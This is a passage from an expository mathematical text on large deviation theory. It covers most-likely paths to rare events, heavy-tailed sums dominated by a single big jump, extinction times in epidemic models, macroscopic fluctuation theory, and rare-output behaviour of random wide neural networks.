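Even when one point dominates, it determines only part of the outcome. Given that the sum is at least 120, each number is typically about 1.2 higher than usual but still varies by the usual amount. Dematteis and colleagues show that the outcome becomes predictable in the direction that produces the event, while fluctuations in the other directions keep their ordinary size.

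Exact symmetries have a similar effect. The well in a Lifshitz tail can sit anywhere in the crystal without changing the exponent, so physicists have to integrate over all its positions, which contributes to the factor in front of the exponential. That factor can be large. In three dimensions, when |E|^(1/2)/w² equals 1, the exponential is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, and Rozas Garcia and Hofmann's prefactor multiplies it by about 8,800. Such factors are also easy to get wrong, and their calculation corrected a published result for two dimensions.

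The theory assumes that the noise is weak, and real noise may not be weak enough. *Saddle avoidance of noise-induced transitions in multiscale systems* (2023) compares simulated transitions with the instanton in the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simple two-variable description of a nerve cell. When the parameter that sets the relative speed of the variables was 1 or 10, the average simulated path closely matched the instanton. When it was 0.1 or 0.01, the simulated paths crossed the boundary between the two states before reaching the pass, which the instanton always goes through. These paths still bunched tightly around a common route, so bunching alone is poor evidence that a system follows the path with the least action.

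The time-reversal rule may not hold outside equilibrium. Touchette and Harris (2011), in *Large deviation approach to nonequilibrium systems*, define an equilibrium system as one in which every history is exactly as probable as its reverse. Systems driven from outside, such as stirred fluids, generally break this condition, and then the path to a rare state need not be the reverse of the path back.

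The effect appears when the particle moves in a plane, with the same pull toward the centre and a steady anticlockwise circulation at angular speed ω. Without noise, it spirals inward anticlockwise. The reverse of this motion would spiral outward clockwise, against the circulation, with action (1 + ω²)a². The path of least action spirals outward anticlockwise, because moving with the circulation requires no noise, and its action is a². If ω = 1, anyone who assumes time reversal doubles the exponent and estimates a one-in-a-million probability as one in a trillion. *Switching path distribution in multi-dimensional systems* (2008) reports measurements on a driven oscillator that also show different paths up and down.

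The prefactor is also more complicated in systems without time-reversal symmetry. Maier and Stein show in *The Escape Problem for Irreversible Systems* that the formula for the average escape time in these systems depends on the dynamics along the whole escape path.

Everything so far has also relied on light tails. When the parts of a system have heavy tails, a single part may account for the whole excess. Cator and Ferrari call this condensation, and no tilted distribution describes the result.

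### Warning signs and where to search

If nearly all occurrences of an event follow one route, the early part of the route is a possible warning sign. In the spring example, a particle that reaches a typically passes a/2 about 0.7 time units earlier. An alarm at a/2 would catch almost every event, but almost all of its warnings would be false. The rest of the climb has an action of 3a²/4, so if a²/ε is 20, only about one visit to a/2 in three million continues to a, to leading order.

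The warning is much more useful when all the randomness is present at the start. Dematteis and colleagues study systems, including light waves in an optical fibre, that evolve without noise from random initial conditions or with random material properties. The starting state and the material properties then determine whether the event will happen. The most likely start that produces the event lies on the edge of the set of starts that do, so a start very close to it can still fail to produce the event. In practice, it is difficult to measure the initial state accurately and early enough.

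Researchers can also use the most likely path to find an event that is too rare to sample. Dematteis and colleagues search for the most likely initial conditions or parameters that produce the event. They run the system, calculate how the outcome responds to small changes in each parameter, and adjust the parameters step by step to lower the exponent. The minimiser gives them an estimate of the event's probability and a concrete example of how it happens.

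A search for the most likely path can stop at one that has less action than nearby paths but not the least overall. The action of any path is at least as large as the true minimum, so when noise is weak, the probability estimated from any path is a lower bound on the event's probability, to exponential order. A search that finds only high-action paths therefore does not show that the event is rare, because it may have missed a path with less action.

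## Heavy tails: when one large term causes the whole deviation

Cramér's theorem requires E[exp(θX)] to be finite for some positive θ. This fails if X exceeds x with probability exp(−√x). The mean of X is 2 and its standard deviation is about 4.5, which look unremarkable, but for every positive θ, exp(θx) eventually grows faster than exp(−√x) shrinks, so E[exp(θX)] is infinite. No tilted distribution exists for any such θ, and the Chernoff bound shows only that the probability of a large upward deviation is at most 1. *Understanding Rare but Catastrophic Events via Heavy-tailed Large Deviations* (Rhee, 2019) lists file sizes, financial losses and blackouts among the quantities with heavy tails.

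### Why one large term is cheaper than two

Suppose two independent quantities each exceed a large value x with probability of order exp(−√x), and they add up to 400. If one supplies nearly all of the total, the probability is of order exp(−√400) = e⁻²⁰. If each supplies 200, it is of order exp(−2√200), or about e⁻²⁸, so the single large value is more likely. For two independent standard normal quantities that add up to 10, the even split is more likely. Two values of 5 have a probability of order exp(−2 · 5²/2) = e⁻²⁵, while a single value of 10 has one of order exp(−10²/2) = e⁻⁵⁰.

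The curvature of the exponent determines whether the deviation is concentrated in one term or spread over many. The square root flattens out, so making a large term larger adds less to the exponent than making a second term large. The square steepens, so the deviation is most likely to be spread over as many terms as possible. Rhee calls the spread-out case the conspiracy principle, because everything goes slightly wrong at once, and the concentrated case the catastrophe principle. *Catastrophes, Conspiracies, and Subexponential Distributions* (Nair, Wierman and Zwart, 2022) uses the same vocabulary. Probabilists more often call the concentrated case a single big jump.

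The standard class of distributions with this property is called subexponential. For nonnegative quantities, a distribution is subexponential if

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows

The chance that at least one of the two terms exceeds x is also close to 2P(X₁ > x). So when the sum exceeds a high level x, one term almost always exceeds x by itself. Power laws, the lognormal distribution and tails of the form exp(−x^α) with α between 0 and 1 are subexponential.

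For n terms the corresponding result is

P(S_n > x) ≈ n P(X > x)

where S_n is the sum, and both S_n and X are measured from their means. Half of the argument is short. Let p be the probability that one term exceeds x. When np is small, at least one of the n terms does so with probability close to np. The other terms usually add up to something near their mean, so the sum is then about x or more. Two terms exceed x with probability at most (np)²/2, which is negligible.

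The harder half is to show that the sum rarely gets there in any other way. Denisov, Dieker and Shneer (2008), in *Large Deviations for Random Walks Under Subexponentiality*, sort the outcomes by how many terms exceed a cutoff:

- Outcomes with two or more terms above a suitable cutoff contribute almost nothing.
- Outcomes with no term above it contribute almost nothing either, provided x is too far out for many small steps to reach.
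- With exactly one term above it, the rest of the sum stays within its ordinary fluctuations, so the large term has to be close to x. The probability of this is about nP(X > x), provided the tail hardly changes over a distance the size of those fluctuations.

The probability of a fixed deviation of the average now falls much more slowly as n grows. For tails like exp(−x^α), the exponent grows as n^α instead of n. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (Gantert, Prochno and Tuchel, 2026) traces this result to work by Nagaev in the 1960s. With α = ½, doubling the number of terms multiplies the exponent by only 1.41. The ordinary rate function, which measures exponents proportional to n, is therefore zero everywhere above the mean.

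### The crossover for a thousand terms

Sums of terms from a subexponential distribution with finite variance still obey the central limit theorem, so their moderate deviations come from many small shifts. A collective deviation of x above the mean has exponent x²/(2nσ²), and a single jump has the exponent of one term's tail. The single jump becomes the more likely cause where its exponent is smaller.

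Take 1,000 independent quantities with tail exp(−√x). Each has variance 20, so the sum has mean 2,000 and standard deviation 141.

| Sum above its mean | Standard deviations | Exponent if all terms shift, x²/40,000 | Exponent if one term jumps, √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.8 | 4 | 20 |
| 800 | 5.7 | 16 | 28.3 |
| 1,170 | 8.3 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| 2,000 | 14.1 | 100 | 44.7 |

The exponents are equal when x^(3/2) = 40,000, or x ≈ 1,170. In the last row, the normal curve gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵, while 1,000 × exp(−√2,000) is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

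This comparison leaves out the possibility that a jump and a collective shift share the work. Smith (2025), in *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums*, gives the exponent for a jump of size z with the other terms making up the remainder:

z^α + (x − z)²/(2nσ²)

Minimising over z moves the crossover in the example to about 1,105. Below this value, the minimising z is zero. Just above it, z jumps to 737, so one term supplies two thirds of the deviation and the other 999 together supply the remaining 368. As x grows further, the large term's share of the deviation approaches 100%. Physicists call this change a condensation transition, by analogy with vapour collecting into a drop.

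Comparing only the exponents also leaves out a factor of 1,000 in the probability of a jump, because any of the 1,000 terms could be the large one. With this factor and the full normal tail probability included, a pure jump and a pure collective shift are equally likely at about 900 above the mean, or 6.4 standard deviations, where each has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. A thousand terms are therefore too few for the limiting theory to locate the transition accurately.

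Smith found the same problem in exact numerical calculations. For sums of 201 terms with α = ½, the leading-order formula underestimated the probabilities near the transition by several orders of magnitude. Errors of this size can persist with 10,000 terms. Smith's corrected formula adds the probabilities of the collective and one-jump scenarios near the transition, including their prefactors, and agrees very well with the exact results.

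In *A Gaussian-Remainder Hierarchy for Sums of Random Variables with Big-Jump Statistics*, Burov (2026) approximates the whole distribution of the sum with one formula. It keeps the exact distribution of one term, replaces the sum of the others with a bell curve, allows any term to be the one treated exactly, and subtracts the double counting. For 50 terms, the formula followed the exact density through the centre, the crossover and the tail. For 500 terms, it fell visibly below the exact density near the crossover, where outcomes with more than one unusually large term also matter. Convergence to the limiting rate function is slow, and differences are still visible at 100,000 terms.

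The formula nP(X > x) can be inaccurate even when a single jump dominates the deviation. With a tail of exp(−√x), one jump dominates beyond a distance that grows as n^(2/3), but the tail is flat enough for the formula to be accurate only when x is much larger than n. For a deviation of 1,170 above the mean in the example, the formula gives about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Allowing the other terms to contribute part of the deviation raises the estimate more than tenfold.

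### Power laws

The crossover comes much sooner when the tail is a power law. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, start from a formula of Nagaev's for tails that fall roughly as x^(−β) with β above 2, so that the variance is finite. Under a mild extra condition on the moments,

P(S_n > x) ≈ (normal tail probability) + n P(X > x)

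for every x from √n upwards. The terms of this sum correspond to the collective and one-jump scenarios. They become comparable near x = σ√((β − 2) n ln n), and in a narrow range around this point both contribute substantially. With β = 3 and a thousand terms, that is only about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. With a million terms it is 3.7, whereas for the tail exp(−√x) the corresponding distance is 26.

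Berger and colleagues extend the analysis to some distributions with infinite variance whose sums still approach a bell curve. They also describe how the individual terms behave when the sum is large, on both sides of the crossover. For power laws with β below 2, sums no longer approach a bell curve, the collective regime disappears, and every large deviation comes from one big jump.

### Events that need several jumps

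Some events require more than one large jump. An insurer may buy reinsurance that pays the part of any claim above a fixed limit. If the insurer can absorb more than twice that limit but less than three times it, ruin takes at least three large claims. Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2017), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Heavy-Tailed Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, prove that the smallest number of jumps that can produce an event determines how fast its probability falls as n grows. If single terms exceed x with a probability of about x^(−α), one jump of a size proportional to n has probability of order n^(1−α), and an event that needs J such jumps has probability of order n^(J(1−α)). For α = 3 and n = 1,000, this gives roughly 10⁻⁶ for one jump and 10⁻¹⁸ for three, ignoring constant factors.

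If the limit stays fixed as n grows, the terms are bounded and Cramér's theorem applies again. Chong and Borovkov (2025), in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*, study limits that rise with n faster than the crossover distance for power laws. For deviations below the limit, the one-jump formula is unchanged. A deviation between one and two times the limit takes two large terms, one between two and three times the limit takes three, and so on. Just above an exact multiple, the most likely outcome has that many terms at the limit, and either the ordinary fluctuations of the other terms or one more jump covers the small gap.

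Even without any limit, several jumps can occur if the event involves more than one total. Gantert and colleagues prove that when k totals must all be large, at most k jumps typically account for the event. One jump can raise several totals. An insurer could suffer extreme fire and flood losses from a single disaster or from two separate ones, and the joint tail of the two losses determines which is more likely.

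### Light tails that still produce a jump

*Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) describes as "folklore" the idea that when light-tailed terms have a large sum, they are all of similar size. This rule works well for bell curves but has exceptions. In *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, Lehtomaa (2015) compares how two independent draws divide a large total d under two light-tailed densities, one proportional to exp(−x − √x) and the other to exp(−x + √x).

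The factor exp(−x) does not affect how the total is divided, because exp(−x) × exp(−(d − x)) equals exp(−d) for every split, so only the square roots matter. With the minus sign, they favour lopsided splits, in which one draw supplies nearly everything. The plus sign gives the density a heavier tail but favours an even split. Lehtomaa's general condition is on the curvature of the logarithm of the density far out in the tail, which also decided between one jump and two at the start of this section. For a purely exponential density, the curvature is zero and every split is equally likely.

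When many terms each have density proportional to exp(−x − √x), a large deviation of their sum can combine a shift in every term with one very large term. Tilting the density with θ = 1 cancels the exponential factor and leaves a density proportional to exp(−√x), whose mean is 6. For any larger θ, the expected value of e^(θX) is infinite, so no tilted density exists. A shift in every term can therefore produce averages up to 6, but no tilt produces a higher one. A theorem by Denisov and colleagues for exponentially damped subexponential distributions like this one implies that, for large enough totals, a single term supplies the excess above 6 per term.

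Cramér's theorem can give the correct exponent for a sum even when one term accounts for the excess. Light tails therefore don't guarantee that a large deviation comes from many terms each contributing a little.

### What ordinary data leave open

Data on moderate deviations contain almost no information about which regime applies further out. Smith gives a theoretical argument for this. Cutting off a heavy tail at some high level makes the distribution light-tailed, so Cramér's theorem applies. But the cut barely changes the mean, the variance or the other quantities that control moderate deviations of the sum, so the probabilities of those deviations stay almost the same.

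In the example with 1,000 terms, a million observed sums contain a billion draws. The chance that a draw exceeds 500 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so about four in five data sets of this size contain no such draw. Those data sets would look the same if no draw could exceed 500. A single large term is the most likely cause of a sum 2,000 above its mean, but under that limit no single term could cause such a deviation. Recording every term is much better than recording only the totals, because each sum then provides a thousand observations of the tail, but the analyst still has to extrapolate beyond the largest recorded term.

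The choice matters because the two regimes call for different safeguards. In Rhee's comparison of insurers, capping each claim makes ruin far less likely when claims are heavy-tailed, because it rules out the single catastrophic claim. When claims are light-tailed, the cap doesn't change the leading exponent of the ruin probability, because ruin comes from many slightly expensive claims that all fall below the cap. That insurer has to limit the overall drift toward ruin, for instance by charging higher premiums.

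Monitoring the running total also works only when the tails are light, because the total then usually climbs steadily toward ruin, which leaves time to notice. A heavy-tailed total typically looks ordinary until it jumps at a random moment, so its earlier path gives no warning. Guarding against such a jump requires identifying in advance which part of the system could become extreme.

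## Solved models in which a coarse description keeps or loses the rare events

Ordinary data rarely show whether the details a coarse description omits matter for rare events. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, one can check by comparing the description's predicted probability with the true one.

### An epidemic that always ends

In the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model, N people mix freely, and anyone who recovers can catch the infection again at once. Each infected person recovers at rate 1, so the unit of time is the average length of an infection. If a share x of the population is infected, each infected person passes the infection on at rate R(1 − x), where R is the number of people one case would infect in a population with no other cases. The simplest coarse description follows only the average:

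dx/dt = Rx(1 − x) − x

When R is above 1, any initial infected share above zero settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 80% for R = 5. According to this equation, the infection therefore never dies out.

In a finite population, the infection always dies out eventually. The number of infected people rises or falls by one at a time, and once it reaches zero it stays there. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction in Finite Spatially Inhomogeneous Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered* (2026) describes extinction as the only stationary state of the random process, although the infection can persist for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

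The diffusion approximation is a better coarse description that adds noise. Over a short time, the change in the number infected has a mean equal to expected infections minus expected recoveries, and a variance equal to their sum. The approximation replaces the jumps with a bell curve with this mean and variance. For R = 5 and N = 100, the exact process and the diffusion model both give about 80 infected people with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The diffusion model also predicts that the infection eventually dies out.

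Doering, Sargsyan and Sander (2005), in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, compared its extinction time with the exact one. Both grow exponentially with N, but the exponents per person differ:

True exponent: ln R − 1 + 1/R
Diffusion exponent: 2[(1 − 1/R) − (2/R) ln((R + 1)/2)]

For R = 5 and N = 100, the exponent is 80.9 in the true model and 72.1 in the diffusion model. The diffusion model therefore predicts extinction about 7,000 times too early, or about 5,100 times once the factors in front of the exponentials are included. The true average time to extinction is about 10³⁴ times the average length of an infection.

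| R | True exponent per person | Diffusion exponent per person | Factor by which extinction is too fast, N = 100 | Same factor, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0721 | 0.0716 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.189 | 1.5 | 59 |
| 3 | 0.432 | 0.409 | 10 | 8 × 10⁹ |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.721 | 6,900 | 2 × 10³⁸ |

(The factors use the exponents alone.)

A still cruder method, fitting a bell curve to the usual number of cases, errs in the other direction. With mean 80 and variance 20, the curve has an exponent of 160 at zero cases, about twice the true value, so it underestimates the extinction rate. The previous description overestimates the rate, although both have the same mean and variance as the true process.

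### What the diffusion model gets wrong

The error comes from the most likely path to extinction. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016) derives such paths for a range of population models. Along the path in the SIS model, infections happen at the normal recovery rate and recoveries at the normal infection rate, so the epidemic shrinks along the reverse of its usual growth.

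When few people are infected and R = 5, each infected person normally causes new infections at rate 5 and recovers at rate 1. On the path to extinction, the infection rate is 1 and the recovery rate is 5. Infections and recoveries follow Poisson statistics, so observing a rate b when the true rate is a adds b ln(b/a) − b + a to the exponent per unit of time. The missing infections add 2.39 and the extra recoveries add 4.05, for a total of 6.44 per infected person per unit of time.

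The diffusion model keeps only the net change. Reversing the drift from +4 to −4 against noise of variance 6 adds 8²/(2 × 6) = 5.33, which is too little, so the model predicts extinction too soon. Near 80 cases, infections and recoveries are almost equally frequent, so swapping them changes little and the two calculations agree. As with the coin tosses earlier, the diffusion model replaces the rate function with a parabola that matches it only near the typical value.

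The diffusion approximation's error in the extinction time grows with the population size N, because N multiplies the error in the exponent. Doering and colleagues found the approximation reliable only quite near the threshold R = 1, where the typical number of cases is much smaller than N and the true and approximate exponents are both close to (R − 1)²/2. Ecologists had earlier found that the approximation agreed well with numerical calculations for a similar population model, but Doering and colleagues point out that all the cases tested were near the threshold. Assaf and Meerson conclude that away from such thresholds, the error in the extinction time usually grows exponentially with population size.

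Doering and colleagues adjusted the drift and noise until the diffusion model had the correct exponent, but the factor multiplying the exponential was then wrong. Except just above the threshold, no single diffusion equation reproduced both the extinction time and the long-lived state before extinction.

When everyone mixes freely, the number of cases fully describes the present state, so one does not have to track each person. The methods that Assaf and Meerson review also use only population counts, but they keep the separate rates of the individual jumps, and their extinction times agree very well with simulations. The diffusion model's mean and variance do not determine the size of the jumps. If cases arrived in clusters of ten, for example, one could choose rates that give the same mean and variance, but the exponent would be different.

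If people infect only their contacts in a network, the number of cases is no longer enough to describe the epidemic. *Variance of the SIS Epidemic on Networks* (Farkaš, Morel Balbi and colleagues, 2026) notes that even ordinary fluctuations depend on features of the network that do not affect the epidemic's average course. Its approximation for the variance agreed closely with simulations, except near the threshold and in networks where some people have far more contacts than others. This comparison tested only typical behaviour, and the SIS results give no reason to expect the approximation to be as accurate for extinction.

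### A gas in which two coefficients are enough

Some coarse descriptions predict rare events correctly. The standard example is the symmetric exclusion process, in which particles sit on a line of sites, at most one to a site. Each particle hops to the site on its left or right at equal rates, but only if that site is empty.

On large scales, the gas has a density ρ and a current j (the net flow of particles) at each place and time. The typical current is J = −D ∂ρ/∂x, where D is the diffusion coefficient, so particles flow from dense regions to sparse ones. The mobility χ measures how strongly the current responds to a force. In suitable units, D = 1 and χ = ρ(1 − ρ), where χ has this form because a hop requires both a particle and an empty site next to it.

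Macroscopic fluctuation theory, which Lorenzo Bertini, Giovanni Jona-Lasinio and others developed from the early 2000s, uses only these two coefficients to give the probability of any history of density and current:

P(history) ≈ exp(−A/ε), with A = ¼ ∫∫ (j − J)²/χ dx dt

Here ε is the spacing between sites divided by the length of the system, so 1/ε is the number of sites. As in the action of a single noisy particle, only departures from the typical motion add to the exponent. *Macroscopic fluctuation theory* (Bertini, De Sole and colleagues, 2014) compares A to the heat that the extra current would generate in an electrical circuit with resistance 1/χ.

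This formula, too, treats the noise as Gaussian, yet its predictions for rare events are correct. There are two reasons.

The first is local equilibrium. A stretch of the line can be short compared with the whole system and still contain many particles. Hopping brings such a stretch to equilibrium long before its density changes noticeably. Its average behaviour, including D and χ, then depends only on its density, not on the particles' exact positions.

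The second is diffusive scaling. A density change spreads over a distance L in a time proportional to L², and each particle hops very many times during that time. An unusual current would become typical if a suitable force F were added. This force does work of only about Fε in a single hop, so it changes the hopping rate by a factor of exp(Fε/2). With a thousand sites and F = 2, the rate changes by 0.1%. For such small changes, the Poisson formula and its parabola nearly agree, and the difference vanishes as the system grows. In the epidemic, by contrast, the rates near extinction change by a factor of five however large the population is.

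The probabilities of large-scale events can be non-Gaussian even when the noise in each small region is Gaussian, because D or χ can vary with the density. At equilibrium, the second derivative of the free energy per site equals D/χ, the ratio of the two coefficients that describe ordinary flow. For the exclusion process this is 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)), and integrating twice gives ρ ln ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ), which also follows from Boltzmann's count of arrangements. If half the sites are typically full, adding ln 2 gives exactly the rate function of a fair coin.

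### Exact checks on the theory

Away from equilibrium we have no such simple count to compare with, so the best evidence comes from models that mathematicians can also solve particle by particle. One is an exclusion process whose ends are held at different densities. Bernard Derrida, Joel Lebowitz and Eugene Speer calculated the probabilities of its density profiles from the microscopic rules, and Bertini and colleagues recovered their result from the macroscopic theory. The theory also predicts that in some models an unusual current is most likely to come from a travelling density wave instead of a steady flow. Simulations of a model of heat conduction later showed such a wave.

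Events that unfold over a limited time were harder to solve. The most likely history satisfies two coupled equations. The equation for the density runs forward from the start, and the equation for the force-like field driving the fluctuation runs backward from the end. Mallick, Moriya and Sasamoto (2022), in *Exact solution of the macroscopic fluctuation theory for the symmetric exclusion*, found a change of variables that turns these equations into a pair that can be solved by a known method. They obtained the optimal density at the start and end, and the probability of any net number Q of particles crossing the midpoint by time T. Derrida and Antoine Gerschenfeld had derived the same probability in 2009 from the hopping rules.

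If every site on the left starts full and every site on the right starts empty, the result is

ln E[exp(λQ)] ≈ √(T/π) × Σ (−1)^(k−1) (e^λ − 1)^k / k^(3/2)

with the sum over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When each particle tries to hop at rate 1 in each direction, about 56 particles have crossed by T = 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 4. What is the chance that the right half is empty at that time? Letting λ go to minus infinity gives about e⁻¹⁴⁷. A bell curve with the correct mean and variance of Q gives e⁻⁹⁶, which is too large by a factor of about e⁵¹. Both calculations use Gaussian noise, but the macroscopic theory applies it to the current at each place and time, while the bell curve applies it to the total.

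Krajenbrink and Le Doussal (2025), in *Integrability and exact large deviations of the weakly-asymmetric exclusion process*, extended the exact results to particles that hop slightly more often in one direction. For very large currents, the exponent grows as the cube of the current, so doubling the current multiplies the exponent by eight, compared with four for a bell curve. The bias in their model shrinks as the observation time grows. If the bias stays fixed instead, the fluctuations follow different laws, which macroscopic fluctuation theory does not cover. *An integrable approach to macroscopic fluctuation theory for the multispecies SSEP* (2026) treats gases with several kinds of particle.

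All of these checks compare the theory with other mathematics. Bertini and colleagues note that present methods cannot derive the theory from molecules obeying Newton's laws. At the time of their review, its support came from lattice models and simulations. The results establish that a coarse theory can be right about rare events, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular real fluid meets its assumptions.

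### Rare regions in disordered magnets

In some materials, details that a coarse description omits affect even ordinary average measurements. Robert Griffiths showed in 1969 that a magnet with randomly missing atoms behaves anomalously at temperatures where the sample as a whole has no magnetisation. Rare regions where, by chance, no atoms are missing cause this behaviour, much like the rare clusters of impurities that cause Lifshitz tails.

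Suppose a fraction p of the sites hold magnetic atoms. A region of V sites has no gaps with probability p^V, or exp(−cV) with c = −ln p. The atoms in such a region can line up with one another even when their surroundings are disordered. In some magnets close to absolute zero, the region reverses direction as a unit by quantum tunnelling, at a rate that also falls exponentially with V, as exp(−aV) for some constant a.

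The two exponentials combine into a power law. At temperature T, a region responds strongly to a magnetic field if its tunnelling energy is below about T. The number of such regions is proportional to T^(c/a), and each contributes about 1/T to the susceptibility, the magnet's response to a weak field. Their total contribution is therefore proportional to T^(c/a − 1), apart from slowly varying factors.

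If c/a is ½, cooling the sample a hundredfold reduces the number of these regions tenfold, but each responds a hundred times as strongly, so their total response grows tenfold. A model that spreads the missing atoms evenly through the magnet has the same average composition, but its susceptibility stays finite as the temperature falls. The effect is much weaker in the equilibrium properties of non-quantum magnets.

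### When the coarse variables determine the exponent

The contraction principle gives the correct exponent for each rare path of the coarse variables. A coarse description keeps the rare events if the quantities it retains are enough to calculate that exponent. In the exclusion process, the density is enough together with D and χ. In the epidemic, the number of cases is enough only together with the rates and sizes of the jumps. In the diluted magnet, the average composition is not enough.

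Bertini and colleagues discuss a model with both kinds of noise, in which particles hop as in the exclusion process but also appear and disappear. The hopping part of the action is still quadratic, because each hop needs only a small bias. The part for births and deaths keeps its full Poisson form, because a large fluctuation can change those rates severalfold. Using a quadratic form for both parts would still give the correct average density and ordinary fluctuations, so getting those right is no evidence that the approximation is safe for rare events. Similarly, scoring an explanation of a neural network only on averages doesn't show that it is reliable for rare events.

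## Theorems about the rare behaviour of random neural networks

Mathematicians can prove the most about a neural network before training, when its weights are still independent random numbers. One averaged quantity per layer is then enough to calculate the output's rate function, just as density was enough for the exclusion process.

In a fully connected network, each neuron computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's activations and passes it through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Programmers often draw each starting weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/n, where n is the width (number of neurons) of the previous layer.

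### Why wide networks have Gaussian outputs

For a fixed input, κ denotes the average squared activation in a layer. Given those activations, each neuron in the next layer receives a sum that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance κ, independently of the other neurons. The next layer's κ is therefore an average of many independent quantities, so it settles at a typical value as the width grows. Once this has happened in every hidden layer (the layers between input and output), the output follows a bell curve. With several inputs, κ becomes a table called the kernel, which contains the average product of activations for each pair of inputs.

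At finite width, κ still varies between draws of the weights, so the output is a mixture of bell curves with different variances. This hardly affects ordinary outputs, but very large ones come disproportionately from draws with high κ.

### The cost of an atypical layer

In January 2026, Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, proved a large deviation principle for these networks. The weights are random, the hidden widths grow in proportion to n, and the depth stays fixed. An ordinary output does not grow with n, so the theorem concerns outputs about √n times larger than usual. For one input and one output number,

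P(output/√n near y) ≈ exp(−n I(y)), with I(y) = min over κ of {y²/(2κ) + K(κ)}

Here K(κ) is the rate function for the average squared activation in the last hidden layer. The first term measures how unlikely it is that the final weights line up with the activations, and the second measures how unlikely unusually large activations are. K comes from applying Cramér's theorem one layer at a time, adding the resulting rate functions and minimising the sum over the values in between. Doubling a layer's width doubles its contribution to the sum for the same deviation.

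Earlier theorems required bounded activation functions, excluded ReLU or covered only finitely many inputs. Macci and colleagues allow ReLU and treat the output as a function on a whole bounded region of inputs. Their result therefore also applies to events such as an extreme output somewhere in the region.

The minimisation has an explicit solution for a linear network, which has no activation function. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, work it out. With one hidden layer and a typical κ of 1,

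K(κ) = ½(κ − 1 − ln κ)

and the most likely κ for an output of y√n is ½(1 + √(1 + 4y²)). Take a width of 100 and an output ten standard deviations from zero, so y = 1. The best κ is 1.62, and the rate is 0.377 instead of the Gaussian 0.5. The estimated probability is e⁻³⁷·⁷, about 200,000 times the Gaussian estimate of e⁻⁵⁰.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position. Each set produces a channel, which is a grid of activations. In March 2026, Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli proved what they believe is the first large deviation principle for such networks, in *Large Deviation Principles for Convolutional Bayesian Neural Networks*. The principle holds as the number of channels grows while the depth, the image size and the number of inputs stay fixed. The rate function is again a sum of layer costs, but the kernel now has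 an entry for every pair of positions as well as every pair of inputs.

### Why depth makes tails heavier

Multiply L independent standard bell-curve quantities together. For the product to reach a large x, the cheapest way is for every factor to have size x^(1/L), which gives a tail of order

exp(−(L/2) x^(2/L))

The product has mean 0 and variance 1 whatever L is. At x = 100, however, the exponent is 5,000 for one factor, 100 for two and 32 for three. From three factors on, the tail is heavy in the sense used earlier, although all the factors share the deviation equally. (If one added up many such products, a single big jump could still dominate the sum.)

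A linear network one neuron wide, with L layers of weights, is such a product. In 2019, Mariia Vladimirova and colleagues showed that units in layer L of a random network with Gaussian weights have tails bounded by a function of the form exp(−c x^(2/L)). They called such distributions sub-Weibull.

Papagiannouli and colleagues found the same power in the wide limit. For a linear network with L layers of weights, the rate function is close to y²/2 near zero but grows only as |y|^(2/L) far out. The hidden layers again share the work equally, each multiplying κ by the same factor. Their formulas give these estimates for an output ten standard deviations from zero:

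| Layers of weights | Exponent at width 100 | Factor above the Gaussian estimate, width 100 | Same factor, width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 37.7 | 200,000 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 31.6 | 100 million | 1.6 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 80 billion | 2.6 |

These factors are calculated from the exponents alone. For an output of x standard deviations, the exponent is smaller than the Gaussian exponent by about (L − 1)x⁴/(4n), as long as x is well below √n. The effect of depth therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, and at any fixed x it disappears in a wide enough network.

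The output's tail also depends on the activation function. Papagiannouli and colleagues computed the rate function for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and found that it, too, rises more slowly than the Gaussian parabola. With tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, κ cannot exceed 1, so the output's tail is never heavier than that of a bell curve with variance 1, however many layers the network has.

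To test the theory, the team drew ten million random ReLU networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The measured decay rates moved toward the predicted curve as the width grew. But with ten million samples, the team could observe only events with probability above about e⁻¹⁶. At width 256 this covers rates up to about 0.06, where the curve is still close to a parabola, so the experiment barely tested the non-Gaussian part of the curve at that width.

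Much less is known when depth grows. In *Local Large Deviations for Linear-Region Growth in Random Piecewise-Linear Networks*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) study a network in which every layer folds the interval from 0 to 1 with a slightly random, tent-shaped function. Each fold at most doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph, so n layers give at most 2ⁿ. They prove exponential upper bounds on the probability of unusually many or unusually few pieces, but only partial lower bounds. A piece splits only if it crosses the peak of the next tent, and the number of pieces does not determine how many will split. Their lower bounds therefore also depend on how close the ends of each piece come to 0 and 1.

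### What data changes

Learning can be modelled as Bayesian inference, which starts from the distribution of random weights and gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Bassetti and colleagues proved that fitting a fixed data set leaves the rate function of the kernel unchanged, because it changes the probability of a given kernel by a factor that does not grow exponentially with n. They call this a form of "laziness".

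Papagiannouli and colleagues get a different answer because they multiply the loss, which measures error on the data, by n. The data then affect the exponent, and the new rate function is the old one plus the loss, up to a constant. The most likely kernel differs from the one in the Gaussian limit, and they interpret this difference as the network learning features. Whether the data change the exponent thus depends on their weight relative to the width.

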